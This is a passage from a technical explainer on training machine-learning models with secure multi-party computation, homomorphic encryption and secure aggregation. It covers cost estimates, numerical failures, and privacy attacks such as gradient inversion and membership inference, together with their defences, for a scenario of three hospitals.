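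Zhou tested honest-majority training with 3 to 21 parties, and the time per pass grew almost in proportion to the number of parties. With 21 parties, the protocol tolerates collusion by up to ten of them. All the parties ran on one large machine with a simulated network, so real deployments may scale less smoothly.

The network's design mattered about as much as the packing method that Zhou's work introduced. Image networks use pooling, which shrinks an image by replacing each small window with one number. Taking the window's maximum requires the servers to make comparisons, whereas taking its average needs only additions and a truncation. With three parties, switching from maximum to average cut the time for three passes from 3.86 to 1.88 hours and the traffic from 0.90 to 0.23 terabytes.

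### Fine-tuning a language model on shares

The systems above trained image networks from scratch. Training a language model that way would take far too long under MPC, so Xie's protocol, VeilTune, adapts a public model, RoBERTa-large, to a new task.

VeilTune uses a standard technique called LoRA, which leaves the model's large weight matrices unchanged and trains small additions to them. The original model multiplies its input h by a matrix W. The adapted model computes hW + hAB, where A has four columns and B has four rows. B starts at zero, so the added term has no effect before training. In RoBERTa-large, W has 1,024 rows and columns, or about a million numbers, while A and B together have 8,192. Xie adapts two matrices in each of the last eight of the model's 24 blocks, so the servers train about 131,000 numbers.

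The two computing parties are a data owner with labelled texts and a provider that owns the adapter. Both follow the protocol, and a dealer supplies the triples. Since the original weights are public, the data owner can run the first 16 blocks on its own machine without cryptography. It then splits the results into shares, and the parties run the last eight blocks, the backward pass and the optimiser on shares. After the last step, only the provider receives the trained adapter.

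Each task had 16 training examples per class, and each step processed 32 examples. A step on SST-2, a set of short film reviews to classify as positive or negative, transferred 25.9 gigabytes. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that needs two comparisons and a polynomial for each number, accounted for 15.3 gigabytes of this. The optimiser accounted for 3.3 gigabytes, softmax for 3.1 and the backward pass for 2.9. The backward pass needs little communication because it multiplies mostly by public weights and reuses values saved during the forward pass.

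Longer texts change these proportions. The model uses softmax to weigh each word against every other word in the text, so softmax traffic grows faster than the length. On RTE, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, softmax accounted for 30.4 of the 114.2 gigabytes of traffic per step. The optimiser's traffic stayed at 3.3 gigabytes because it depends only on the size of the adapter.

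VeilTune saves traffic by treating the length of each text as public. Ordinary training pads all the texts in a batch to the same length, but VeilTune's parties process only the real words. Without this, a step on SST-2 would need 42.0 gigabytes of traffic instead of 22.6, not counting the optimiser. The classifier uses a single position in the text for its answer, so in the last block the parties do most of the work for that position alone, which saves another 2.9 gigabytes. A hospital that considers the length of its notes sensitive would have to give up the first saving.

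| Task | Average length (tokens) | Traffic per step | Run at 3 Gbps | Run at 200 Mbps | Steps skipped | Accuracy in the clear | Accuracy under MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 17 | 25.9 GB | 2.5 hours | 27.7 hours | About 10% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| AG News (news topics) | 56 | 71.5 GB | 6.1 hours | 68.1 hours | About 40% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
| RTE (inference) | 68 | 114.2 GB | 6.5 hours | 68.4 hours | About 40% | 66.5% | 65.0% |
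| Yelp (business reviews) | 100 | 136.9 GB | 11.8 hours | 126.2 hours | About half | 92.0% | 90.3% |

Each run had 150 steps, except for RTE, which had 100. The run on SST-2 transferred 3.9 terabytes. The accuracy losses of 0.3 to 1.7 points are averages over only three runs per task, and on SST-2 some runs under MPC did better than their counterparts in the clear.

*SecP-Tuning* (2025) presents an earlier method that avoids the backward pass by trying 20 candidate prompts per step and adjusting them towards those that work best, but it shows the data owner the model's predictions. According to Xie, this method took 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes of traffic on SST-2, while training all the weights under MPC took 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes. Those times come from different hardware, so the traffic figures are the fairer comparison. SecP-Tuning was more accurate than VeilTune on SST-2, at 88.1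 per cent, but it scored only 53.0 per cent on RTE, barely better than guessing between two answers.

### Why the optimiser needs rescaled values

VeilTune uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. On SST-2, 91 per cent of these averages were too small for the encoding to represent. If an average rounds to zero, the division can produce a very large step.

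Xie therefore multiplies every gradient by 8,192 before the update. A gradient of 0.001 becomes 8.192, and its square is about 67. Adam adds a thousandth of each new square to a running average, here about 0.067, which the encoding can represent. Adam then divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of the average of the squares. The numerator and denominator are both 8,192 times larger, so the factor cancels and the step has the correct size.

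Many gradients also become too small to represent as they pass back through the layers, before they reach the optimiser. VeilTune therefore multiplies them by 256 at the start of the backward pass and divides by 256 at the end. This reduced the relative error of the gradient from about 16 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Factors from 64 to 4,096 worked about equally well.

Plain gradient descent avoids most of these problems, and in Keller and Sun's tests it took 343 seconds per pass. AMSGrad, a close relative of Adam, took 513 seconds and used more than twice the traffic, but after five passes it reached 99.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 98.5 for plain gradient descent. The total time to reach a target accuracy is therefore a better basis for comparison than the time per pass.

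### Skipping corrupted steps in secret

VeilTune cancels steps where local truncation has failed. These steps are easy to recognise because normal gradients are around 1 or smaller, while a failure typically produces gradient entries of around 10 million.

The parties compare every entry of the gradient with a public limit of 10 and combine the results into one hidden bit o, which is 1 if all the entries pass. They compute the new value of each weight as usual, but then set

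w ← w + o · (w_new − w)

The weight takes its new value if o is 1, but if o is 0, the weight and the optimiser's averages keep their old values. The parties never open o.

The limit is easy to set because there are few borderline cases. In 1,650 steps from 12 runs, the largest gradient entry was below 1 in 1,037 steps and above a million in 532. In the other 81 steps, it was between 1 and 10,000.

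In one RTE run, 38 of the 100 steps were corrupted. The model reached 65.7 per cent accuracy when those steps were skipped, but only 52.7 per cent, too low to be useful, when they were kept. Skipping the same steps in ordinary training changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so losing them did little harm in itself.

This remedy works less well for longer texts, which involve more products that can fail. If half of all steps fail at 100 tokens and the risk grows in proportion to length, about 3 per cent of steps would succeed at 500 tokens, the length of a fairly short clinical note. A project with long texts would need smaller batches, a larger modulus or exact truncation, all of which take more time or traffic.

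### A medical case

*Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Magara, Havemann and colleagues, 2026) reports training a much smaller network, CellCnn, for a task closer to that of the three hospitals. CellCnn uses measurements of thousands of single cells from a patient to detect rare cells linked to a disease. Hospitals send shares to two servers, and a third machine supplies the triples. The setup assumes that all three machines follow the protocol and do not collude.

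Twenty passes took about 1,200 seconds on a 5 gigabit-per-second network and 2,700 seconds at 1 gigabit per second. To achieve these times, the team replaced Adam with gradient descent with momentum, which needs no square roots or divisions. They also replaced softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class, approximated by the polynomial 0.5 + 0.23323z − 0.00981z³. The polynomial is accurate only for inputs between −3 and 3, so the servers first clip inputs to that range.

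The main test was to recognise infection with cytomegalovirus, a common virus, using data from 14 people for training and six for testing. Averaged over ten splits of the 20 people, the model trained under MPC classified 68.1 per cent correctly, compared with 71.6 per cent for ordinary training. With six test subjects, one mistake changes the score for a split by 17 points, so this difference means little. When classifying groups of cells rather than people, the MPC version was slightly more accurate, at 72.7 per cent against 72.1.

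For leukaemia, ordinary training classified every group of cells correctly in all ten divisions, while the MPC version averaged 93.5 per cent. The task is known to be easy, so the changes made for MPC probably caused the 6.5-point drop. Magara and colleagues did not test which change was responsible.

### Training under homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, a single server can train on encrypted records without exchanging messages during the run. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a small network this way on 4,800 downscaled MNIST images. Ten passes took 2,967 seconds on one GPU and gave 90.35 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.41 per cent for the same computation without encryption.

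That is slow compared with MPC on a fast network. Keller and Sun's three servers ran all 60,000 full-size images through a simple network in 31 seconds, over 100 times faster per image. The encrypted run spends much of its time on arithmetic. This includes a refresh that the server must repeat regularly, because each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity. In Mihara's test, one refresh took almost half a second.

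Mihara's design also assumes that one trusted person owns the decryption key, and three hospitals have no such person. PriCell, an earlier system for the cell-analysis task that Magara and colleagues studied, splits the key so that every hospital must take part to decrypt anything. With ten parties at 1 gigabit per second, it completed 20 passes in 1,550 seconds, faster than the MPC version at that speed. But it had to leave out ReLU, and it classified only 63.3 per cent of cell groups correctly, compared with 72.7 per cent under MPC.

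In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) compared inference under MPC and homomorphic encryption on the same hardware. The network limited MPC, while computing power and GPU memory limited homomorphic encryption. They expect processors to improve faster than long-distance networks, which would gradually favour homomorphic encryption.

### Estimating a run in advance

A project can estimate the length of a run from four numbers, which it can measure in a test of a few steps:

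time ≈ steps × (traffic per step ÷ bandwidth + rounds per step × delay)

Traffic is the data one party sends per step. Bandwidth is usually given in bits, so traffic in gigabytes must be multiplied by eight before comparing the two. A round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the next can begin.

VeilTune's run on SST-2 over the slow network lets us check estimated training time against measured time. Sending the reported 25.9 gigabytes per step at 200 megabits per second would take 1,036 seconds, but the step took only 664. The 25.9 gigabytes therefore appears to include both data sent and data received, which travel at the same time. One direction then carries about 13 gigabytes, or 104 gigabits, which takes 518 seconds. Xie counted 1,208 rounds per step without the optimiser, which add 48 seconds at 40 milliseconds each. The estimate is therefore 566 seconds per step, or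 23.6 hours for 150 steps, compared with a measured 27.7 hours.

On the fast network, the same calculation gives 1.5 hours, but the run took 2.5. The formula leaves out computation, which takes a larger share of the time on a fast network, so its estimate is a lower limit. Timing one step on a local network shows roughly how much to add. The estimate also leaves out delivery of the dealer's material, of which VeilTune needs 6.8 gigabytes per step. Delivering it for the whole run would take about 11 hours at 200 megabits per second, though this can be done beforehand.

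For small models, network delay matters more than bandwidth. Zhou's simplest neural network needed 0.16 hours for three training passes on a local network and 34 hours on a simulated wide-area one. The traffic was only 0.04 terabytes, which takes less than an hour to send at the test's 100 megabits per second. The servers spent almost all the remaining time waiting for messages, so more bandwidth would hardly have helped. Larger batches would reduce the waiting, because the number of communication rounds per step does not depend on batch size.

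The three hospitals' logistic regression is smaller still. Suppose they have 9,000 records with 100 features each, use batches of 128 and go through the data ten times, which makes about 700 steps. If a step takes 20 rounds of 40 milliseconds each, the whole run takes a little over nine minutes. The traffic is around 0.2 megabytes per step and adds only a few seconds in total.

When a paper doesn't report traffic, readers can estimate it from run times at two bandwidths. In the medical case, going from 5 to 1 gigabit per second added 1,500 seconds. Each gigabit takes 0.8 seconds longer to send at the lower speed (1 second instead of 0.2), so the run must send about 1,500/0.8 = 1,875 gigabits, or 234 gigabytes. Sending that much takes 375 of the 1,200 seconds at the higher speed, which leaves 825 for computation and delay. At 200 megabits per second, the run would take about 2.8 hours, plus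 any extra delay.

The choice of which network to assume depends partly on trust. Servers in the same building have short delays, but one provider probably controls them all. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a wide-area network as the realistic case for MPC. They used cloud prices of $0.02 per gigabyte of traffic and about $0.001 per second for a GPU machine. At those rates, VeilTune's 27.7-hour run would cost roughly $280 for traffic and two machines, excluding the dealer. Time is likely to be a bigger obstacle than money for a job of this size.

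### Finding numerical failures with a twin run

A training run with numerical errors looks normal to the servers, because shares of incorrect values look as random as shares of correct ones. The errors usually first show up in the accuracy of the finished model, or in a measure of progress that the hospitals have agreed to reveal during training.

Accuracy that never rises above chance, as in the RTE run without skipping, points to a gross error, while accuracy that improves and then collapses suggests errors that build up. When Keller and Sun trained LeNet with CrypTen, the model reached 96.7 per cent accuracy after four passes but eventually diverged, even with a low learning rate. They suspect the cause is CrypTen's approximation of the exponential, which gives 0.01803 instead of 0.01832 for an input of −4, an error of more than 1 per cent.

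A training problem is hardest to notice when the model is only somewhat worse than it should be. A network trained with Piranha reaches 55 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the same network reaches 67 per cent in ordinary training. Someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that the task was difficult.

A plaintext twin provides this comparison. It trains the same network in the clear, with the same data, starting weights and batch order, so any difference comes from the MPC version. The hospitals can't pool their real records for this, but they can use public data, artificial records with similar ranges, or one hospital's own data on its own machine.

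Running two versions of the training job without the secure protocol helps to find the cause of poor accuracy. One uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic and shows how well the model should do. The other simulates the secure computation, with the same fixed-point numbers, rounding and approximations. If the simulation does much worse than the floating-point version, the problem is in the number format or the approximations. If the simulation does well but the secure run does badly, the likely causes are a programming error or truncation failures that the simulation leaves out.

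MP-SPDZ includes an emulator for the second kind of twin. A pass takes seconds to minutes, so Keller and Sun used it to try out settings and then confirmed the best one with a real run under MPC. Training diverged with 8 fractional bits, and using more than 16 brought no improvement. If the secure run skips steps, the twin must skip the same ones. When Xie skipped the same steps in both runs on SST-2, the results differed by at most 0.8 points in every setting tested.

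Comparing gradients is quicker than comparing finished models because it takes only one training step. VeilTune's gradient differed from the exact one by 0.54 per cent. When Xie replaced VeilTune's special formulas with CrypTen's standard ones, the error was 800 million times the size of the gradient.

The real run on the pooled records can't have a twin, but the servers could add up the hidden bits that mark corrupted steps and open only the total at the end. A much higher total than in the rehearsals would suggest that the real data contains larger values than the test data did. The hospitals would have to agree beforehand to opening the total, because it is an additional output that depends on their records.

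## Cheaper designs that reveal gradients or other intermediate values

Training entirely on shares can take terabytes of traffic even for a small network, and most of that traffic comes from computation that each hospital could do in the clear on its own machine. The gradient for a batch is the sum of the gradients for its records, so each hospital can compute its own patients' part locally. The hospitals then need cryptography only to add the parts together, and addition is the easiest operation to do on shares.

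This shortcut builds on federated learning. A server sends the current model to every party, each party trains it on its own records and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. An update is either one gradient or the change in the weights after several local steps. In *MPCFL* (Kaminaga, Awaysheh and colleagues, 2023), three clients trained networks locally and split their updates among three servers. Combining the updates took 7 to 16 seconds per round, depending on the network. The servers didn't have to compute comparisons or approximate a sigmoid, because the clients did that work in ordinary arithmetic.

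In return, the parties see a new sum, or a new model, after every round. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a gradient reveals.

### Reading a patient's record from a gradient

For the earlier patient with features (1, 2), whose tumour had spread, the error was −0.5 and the gradient was (−0.5, −1). Most models also have a bias, a constant added to the weighted sum. It works like a weight for a feature that is always 1, so its gradient equals the error, −0.5. Anyone who sees all three gradient values can divide the first two by the third to get 1 and 2, the patient's exact features. The sign of the error also reveals the outcome, because p − y is negative only when y is 1.

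The same division works on a fully connected layer of a neural network, where the gradient for each neuron is the error that reaches it times the layer's inputs. Enthoven and Al-Ars (2020), in *An Overview of Federated Deep Learning Privacy Attacks and Defensive Strategies*, note that the division recovers a single training record in full with very little computation but becomes less reliable as the number of records grows.

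Batching helps protect records because the gradient combines them. Eight patients with 100 features each have 800 unknown values, while the gradient of a logistic regression has only 101. But if a ReLU neuron in the first layer is active for only one of the eight patients, the other seven add nothing to its gradient, and dividing its weight gradients by its bias gradient recovers that patient's inputs exactly.

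Gradients can also reveal rare features. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Some of the model's weights for each vocabulary word have a non-zero gradient only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries reveal which words the user typed. In a hospital's update, a non-zero entry for a rare diagnosis code would show that somebody in the batch has that diagnosis.

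### Gradient inversion, then and now

Attackers can rarely recover a record from a deep network's gradient by such a simple division, so they search for it instead. Zhu and others introduced this method, called gradient inversion, and used it to recover training images from simple networks. The attacker starts with a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the image to bring that gradient closer to the real one. Geiping and others then attacked larger networks and higher-resolution images by matching the gradient's direction instead of its size, and by favouring smooth images, since natural images tend to be smooth.

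Later tests suggest these early results overstated the danger for images. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked several modern image classifiers and three object detectors. They gave the attacker the correct labels and strengthened the attack on networks that rescale values using batch statistics. They concluded that a server that follows the protocol is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, performance-tuned networks, even when the batch is a single image. One small detector leaked, but only when the clients trained it with fixed rescaling statistics.

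However, failed attacks are weak evidence because an attack can fail for trivial reasons. On that same detector, the measure that guides the search changed by about one part in ten billion, so the attack failed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but worked in 64-bit. Valadi and colleagues also left out servers that tamper with the model, and attackers who have learned what plausible images look like by training a generator on similar data. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches, on updates collected over several rounds and on language models. *SPEAR++* (2025), which scales up one family of attacks, states that the conditions that make them a realistic threat are poorly understood.

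None of the reassuring results apply to the three hospitals' model. Valadi and colleagues studied only images, and simple division works best on a logistic regression trained on a table of patient features. They also describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the weights the providers exchanged might expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended.

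### Secure aggregation with three hospitals

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single update. The best-known protocol comes from Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, who designed it for phones that often lose their connection. It needs only one server and works by adding masks that cancel out:

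1. Each hospital creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys round. By combining its own secret key with another hospital's public key, a hospital gets a seed that only the two of them know.
2. Each hospital also draws a private seed. It splits both this seed and its secret key into Shamir shares and sends one share of each, encrypted, to every other hospital.
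3. The hospitals stretch the seeds into masks as long as the gradient. In each pair, one hospital adds their common mask and the other subtracts it. Each hospital also adds the mask from its private seed, then sends the result to the server.
4. The server asks the hospitals for the shares it needs to remove the remaining masks. If a hospital's message arrived, the others release their shares of its private seed. If it did not, they release their shares of its secret key. They never release both for the same hospital.

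Suppose one entry of the gradient is 7, 12 and 5 at the three hospitals, and all arithmetic is modulo 100:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient entry | 7 | 12 | 5 | 24 |
| Mask common to 1 and 2 | +40 | −40 | | 0 |
| Mask common to 1 and 3 | +85 | | −85 | 0 |
| Mask common to 2 and 3 | | +31 | −31 | 0 |
| Private mask | +22 | +64 | +50 | 36 |
| Message to the server | 54 | 67 | 39 | 60 |

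The server adds the messages and gets 60. It rebuilds the three private masks, which add up to 36, and subtracts them to get 24, the correct sum.

Suppose hospital 3 loses its connection before sending its message. The server has 54 + 67, which is 21 modulo 100. The private masks of hospitals 1 and 2 contribute 86 to this sum, and the masks they shared with hospital 3 contribute 85 + 31 = 116. With two shares of hospital 3's secret key, the server can recompute those two shared masks. Subtracting all the masks gives 21 − 86 − 116 = −181, which is 19 modulo 100, the sum of the two remaining hospitals' values, 7 + 12.

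The private masks are needed in case hospital 3 was only slow. If its message arrives after the server has rebuilt hospital 3's secret key, the server can remove the common masks from the message, 39, which leaves 55. That is the gradient entry, 5, plus the private mask, 50, which the server doesn't know. Without private masks, the message would have been 89, and removing the common masks would have revealed the gradient entry, 5.

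A dishonest server could also exploit this step to collect shares of both secrets, by telling hospital 1 that hospital 3 had dropped out and telling hospital 2 that hospital 3 had not. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore add a round in which the parties sign the list of survivors and check each other's signatures before releasing any shares. If the server may cheat and one of the three hospitals may help it, all three must take part in the unmasking, so the protocol can no longer tolerate a dropout.

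The extra traffic is modest. With 1,024 parties and about a million 16-bit numbers each, a party sends and receives 1.73 times as much data as it would by uploading its update in the clear. Dropouts mainly slow the server, which has to recompute their masks. In a test with 500 parties and 100,000 numbers each, the server needed 2 seconds when everybody finished and 62 seconds when a tenth dropped out. Neither the traffic nor the recomputation matters much with three hospitals, but *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies the recomputation as a major bottleneck for large groups. A later protocol, *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead*, reduces each party's work, which then grows far more slowly than the size of the group.

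### Two servers that add shares

With two servers, the hospitals don't need masks that cancel. Each splits its entry into two additive shares and sends one to each server:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Server's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient entry | 7 | 12 | 5 | |
| Share for server A | 60 | 33 | 91 | 84 |
| Share for server B | 47 | 79 | 14 | 40 |

The servers combine their totals, 84 and 40, to get 24. If a hospital drops out, the servers leave out its shares and don't need to recover any keys. The hospitals don't have to exchange keys, and they can go offline after uploading.

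However, the two servers can read every hospital's gradient if they collude, whereas the server in the single-server masking protocol can do so only with help from enough hospitals. Three hospitals that cannot agree on two independent operators may therefore prefer the masking protocol, while a large project with many small clinics will probably find the two servers easier to run.

Both methods produce the same sum, so the attacks on the sum that follow work equally well against either of them.

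### What the sums give away

Secure aggregation hides the individual messages. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested membership inference on the updates individual parties sent while training on small photographs. When the updates were unmasked, the attacker was right about up to 70 per cent of the records it identified as training records. Masking reduced this to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. This result was almost guaranteed, because masked messages are designed to look random. The test did not examine the sum, which the server also sees.

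The sum protects a hospital only if enough others contribute to it. If hospital 3 drops out, hospital 1 can subtract its own 7 from the sum of 19 to get hospital 2's 12. A group of three hospitals should therefore cancel any round that one of them misses.

Hospitals that received only the updated model could still recover the summed gradient. In the earlier example, the weights went from (0.5, −0.25) to (0.55, −0.15) with a learning rate of 0.1. Dividing the change by −0.1 gives the gradient, (−0.5, −1). With plain gradient descent, the same calculation works for any two successive models.

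With secure aggregation, the amount revealed also grows with the number of training steps. The hospitals' logistic regression has 100 features and a bias, and takes about 700 steps. Training on shares would reveal 101 numbers at the end. Secure aggregation would reveal 101 numbers at each step, or about 70,000 in total, all computed from the records.

Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how well summing the parties' updates hides any one of them. Their attacker is a server that sees only the sum and tries to tell which of two candidate updates a party submitted. They found that summing gives weak protection even in a single round, because an update with many values is hard to hide by adding other updates to it.

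An idealised calculation shows why length matters. Suppose the two candidates differ by 1 in every entry, and 100 other parties each contribute independent values with a standard deviation of 1. In any one entry, the others' total has a standard deviation of 10, which is too large for a difference of 1 to stand out. But summed over 10,000 entries, the differences come to 10,000, while the standard deviation of the others' total is only 1,000, so the server can tell the candidates apart almost every time.

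This calculation assumes that the attacker has both candidates and a good idea of how the other updates vary. It also assumes that entries are independent, which real entries are not. Two candidates that differ by only one patient's record would also be much closer together than the two used here. On the other hand, with three hospitals, only two other updates mask each hospital's update, instead of 100. Ngo and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation needs a further protection such as added noise.

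An attacker who finds out that a record was used may still not know who supplied it. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a project among pharmaceutical companies that relies partly on this. A company can test whether somebody trained on a particular compound, but it can't attribute the compound to a specific competitor as long as every company takes part in every round. This is more useful to companies guarding trade secrets than to patients, who may be harmed if anyone learns that they were in a cancer dataset at all. In a group of three hospitals, one that tries to trace another's record also has only two possible sources to consider.

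If the participants change from round to round, an attacker can compare sums that include a party with sums that don't. Subtracting one sum from another doesn't isolate that party's gradient, because the gradients also change between rounds. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that separates out a few informative combinations of the entries in a party's update instead of recovering the whole update. The attack needs only the sums and the lists of participants. The three hospitals can block it by keeping the same participants in every round.

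### A server that sends out different models

The server described so far only observes. In most federated systems, the server also sends out the model, so a dishonest server has some control over the gradients that the parties compute.

Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, use this control to isolate one party. To target hospital 3, the server sends it the correct model and sends the other two a model that always produces a gradient of zero. In a ReLU network, the server can easily do this by making a layer's biases so negative that none of its neurons is ever active, so no error passes back through it. If this is the last hidden layer, the gradient for every weight is zero whatever the records contain. The secure sum is then 0 + 0 + 5 = 5, which is hospital 3's gradient. The attack works just as well with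 thousands of parties, since all the others contribute zeros.

A party might notice that its whole gradient is zero, so Pasquini and colleagues also designed a less visible version. The server alters the target's model so that a few weights, for example two out of millions, have a non-zero gradient only if the batch contains something the server is looking for, such as a particular record. It makes the other parties' gradients zero for those weights only, so the rest of each gradient looks normal. The server then checks the entries for those weights in the sum to learn whether the target's batch contained the record.

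Neither attack breaks the secure aggregation protocol. The server still learns only the sum of the inputs, as the security proof guarantees. But the proof takes honest parties' inputs as given, and here the server has shaped them. The signed list of survivors doesn't prevent this, because it shows who took part but not which model they received.

The hospitals can prevent this by checking that they all have the same model. They can exchange a short fingerprint of the weights before each round and stop if the fingerprints differ. They can also feed the fingerprint into the generator for their common masks. If hospital 3 then receives a different model, its masks no longer match the others', and the server gets a random number instead of a sum.

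For a small group, it is better not to let the server choose the model. The hospitals agree on the starting weights, the server returns the sum to all of them, and each applies the same public update rule. They still need to compare fingerprints in case the server sends them different sums.

Matching fingerprints don't prove that the model is harmless, since the server could send the same malicious model to everyone. Pasquini and colleagues mention an attack by Fowl and others in which the server inserts an extra layer, built so that the gradient preserves information about individual records. Valadi and colleagues point to work showing that parties can detect such changes by inspecting the model or its gradients. This works only if someone at each hospital, or a program they trust, does the inspection.

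Secure aggregation also makes it harder to catch a dishonest hospital. Bonawitz and colleagues note that a party could send double its real values and the others might not notice, because nobody can inspect an individual update.

### Opening hidden representations and scores

Other designs, such as split learning, divide the network instead of the addition. A hospital runs the first few layers on its own machine and sends their output, called the hidden representation, to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and sends back the gradient for that representation. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that reconstruct inputs from hidden representations, recover labels from gradients, or infer sensitive attributes without reconstructing a full record.

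*TL++* (Batbaatar and Yoon, 2026) protects the representations and gradients by splitting them between two servers that must not collude. One server still sees the model's outputs and the labels. Exposing the labels would defeat much of the purpose for three hospitals whose labels record which patients' cancer has spread. To save time, each server runs its layers directly on its own shares, which gives exact results only if those layers use only additions and multiplications by public numbers. With layers that meet this condition, the model reached 90.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.4 per cent for the best unprotected version.

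Opened values can also leak the model owner's information. When a company trains its adapter on a customer's texts, the adapter needs protection as well as the texts. Xie examined three protocols for this setting, SAP, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning. All three hide the texts, but at each step they show the customer something computed with the adapter. SAP reveals hidden representations, while the other two reveal only logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities.

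Xie simulated a data owner trying to copy the adapter. The company had already trained the adapter on 4,000 examples for most tasks, and the protocol then trained it further on the data owner's examples, 32 for a task with two classes. The attacker took the values opened in the last step for one batch of 32 texts, then adjusted a new adapter of the same shape until it produced the same values for those texts. A stronger attacker also added 512 public sentences to the batch to get more values. This still follows the protocol, because parties may choose their inputs.

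The table shows how often the copy and the real adapter gave the same answer on test texts. For comparison, it includes a model that the data owner trained on its own examples without any attack.

| Task | Protocol | Opened values | No attack | Attack on one batch | With public sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | SAP | Hidden representations | 90.6% | 99.2% | Not reported |
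| SST-2 | PrivTuner | Logits | 90.6% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| SST-2 | SecP-Tuning | Logits | 88.1% | 91.0% | 94.3% |
| RTE (inference) | SAP | Hidden representations | 72.4% | 93.0% | Not reported |
| RTE | PrivTuner | Logits | 72.4% | 66.7% | 87.8% |
| RTE | SecP-Tuning | Logits | 72.0% | 69.1% | 82.9% |

On SST-2, the copy made from hidden representations reduced disagreement from 9.4 to 0.8 per cent. These figures overstate the attack's success, because two models trained on such an easy task agree most of the time anyway. RTE is harder and therefore a better test. There, the attacker could still copy the adapter from hidden representations, but logits from the data owner's own 32 texts were useless until the attacker added public sentences.

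The amount of data explains much of this. A film review has about 17 tokens, and the model represents each with 1,024 numbers, so a batch of 32 reviews can yield more than half a million numbers, while the adapter has only about 131,000 weights. The logits for the same batch are 64 numbers, two per review, and the public sentences bring the total to 1,088. That is far too few to determine every weight, but a copy can behave like the original without having the same weights.

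Opening values less often would not have helped much, because a single step already revealed nearly everything the attacker could use. Using the last 100 steps instead of one raised agreement by at most 2.5 points. The attack is consistent with the three protocols' security proofs, which allow the data owner to see the opened values.

### Deciding what to open

Under Xie's rule for this setting, the data owner must never see any value that depends on the adapter, including gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The same reasoning applies to any secret in a training run. Before opening a value, the parties should ask who will see it and whether that party could have computed it from its own inputs and the results it is already due to receive.

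Opening an intermediate value is harmless if it reveals nothing about the private data beyond what the agreed outputs already reveal. The masked differences used in multiplication are harmless because they are random numbers whatever the data. Any value that does reveal more is an additional output of the computation, and it should be on the list that every party approves before training, together with who receives it and how many times. The parties also need to test what an attacker can do with all the opened values together, since 700 harmless-looking sums may reveal more than any one of them.

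The three hospitals have little reason to reveal anything before their logistic regression is finished, because training it entirely on secret shares should take only minutes. Revealing intermediate values makes more sense for a large image network, which might take weeks to train on shares. In that case, the hospitals should add noise to their updates, cancel any round with a missing participant, and compute each new model themselves.

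## What the trained model reveals about its training data

Even if the three hospitals reveal nothing during training, they have to release either the model's weights or its answers to queries afterwards, because otherwise nobody could use the model. Both the weights and the answers depend on the patients' records.

### Why a better protocol does not help

Joint training outputs the model, or only the model's answers if the weights stay secret-shared. Some attacks use only this output, not the messages that the servers exchanged. These attacks would work equally well if a trusted party had done the training, because it would have released the same output.

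Active security, a higher collusion threshold and longer keys limit an attacker's ability to learn from the protocol's messages or tamper with them, but they have no effect on attacks that use only the trained model.

The argument shows that MPC does not change the size of the leak, but not how large the leak is. That depends on the model, the data and the form in which the hospitals release the result. A model that ignored its training data, for example, would reveal nothing about it.

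### Three ways to release a model

The hospitals can hand out copies of the weights, keep the weights on one machine that answers open queries, or leave the weights in shares and answer queries by secure inference.

| Release | Outsider | Client | Fellow trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights handed out | Can do nothing unless somebody publishes or leaks the file | With a copy, can run any attack offline, with unlimited queries | Can do the same, and also knows its own records and the training settings |
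| Open queries | Can query like any client | Sees the scores for any record it submits | Sees the same scores, with the same extra knowledge |
| Secure inference | Can do nothing if only registered clients may query | Sees the same scores, and nobody sees which records it asks about | Sees the same scores, with the same extra knowledge |

Secure inference can make an attack harder to notice, because the servers hold each query only as shares and can count a client's queries but not read them. An ordinary service, which sees the queries, could spot a client who submits the records of one politician after another.

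Keeping the weights secret also does little to prevent membership inference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) reports that attackers who can see inside a model do only slightly better, if at all, than those who see only its answers. The best single clue is the model's loss on a record, which measures how wrong its answer is. Anyone who knows the true outcome can calculate this loss from the model's scores.

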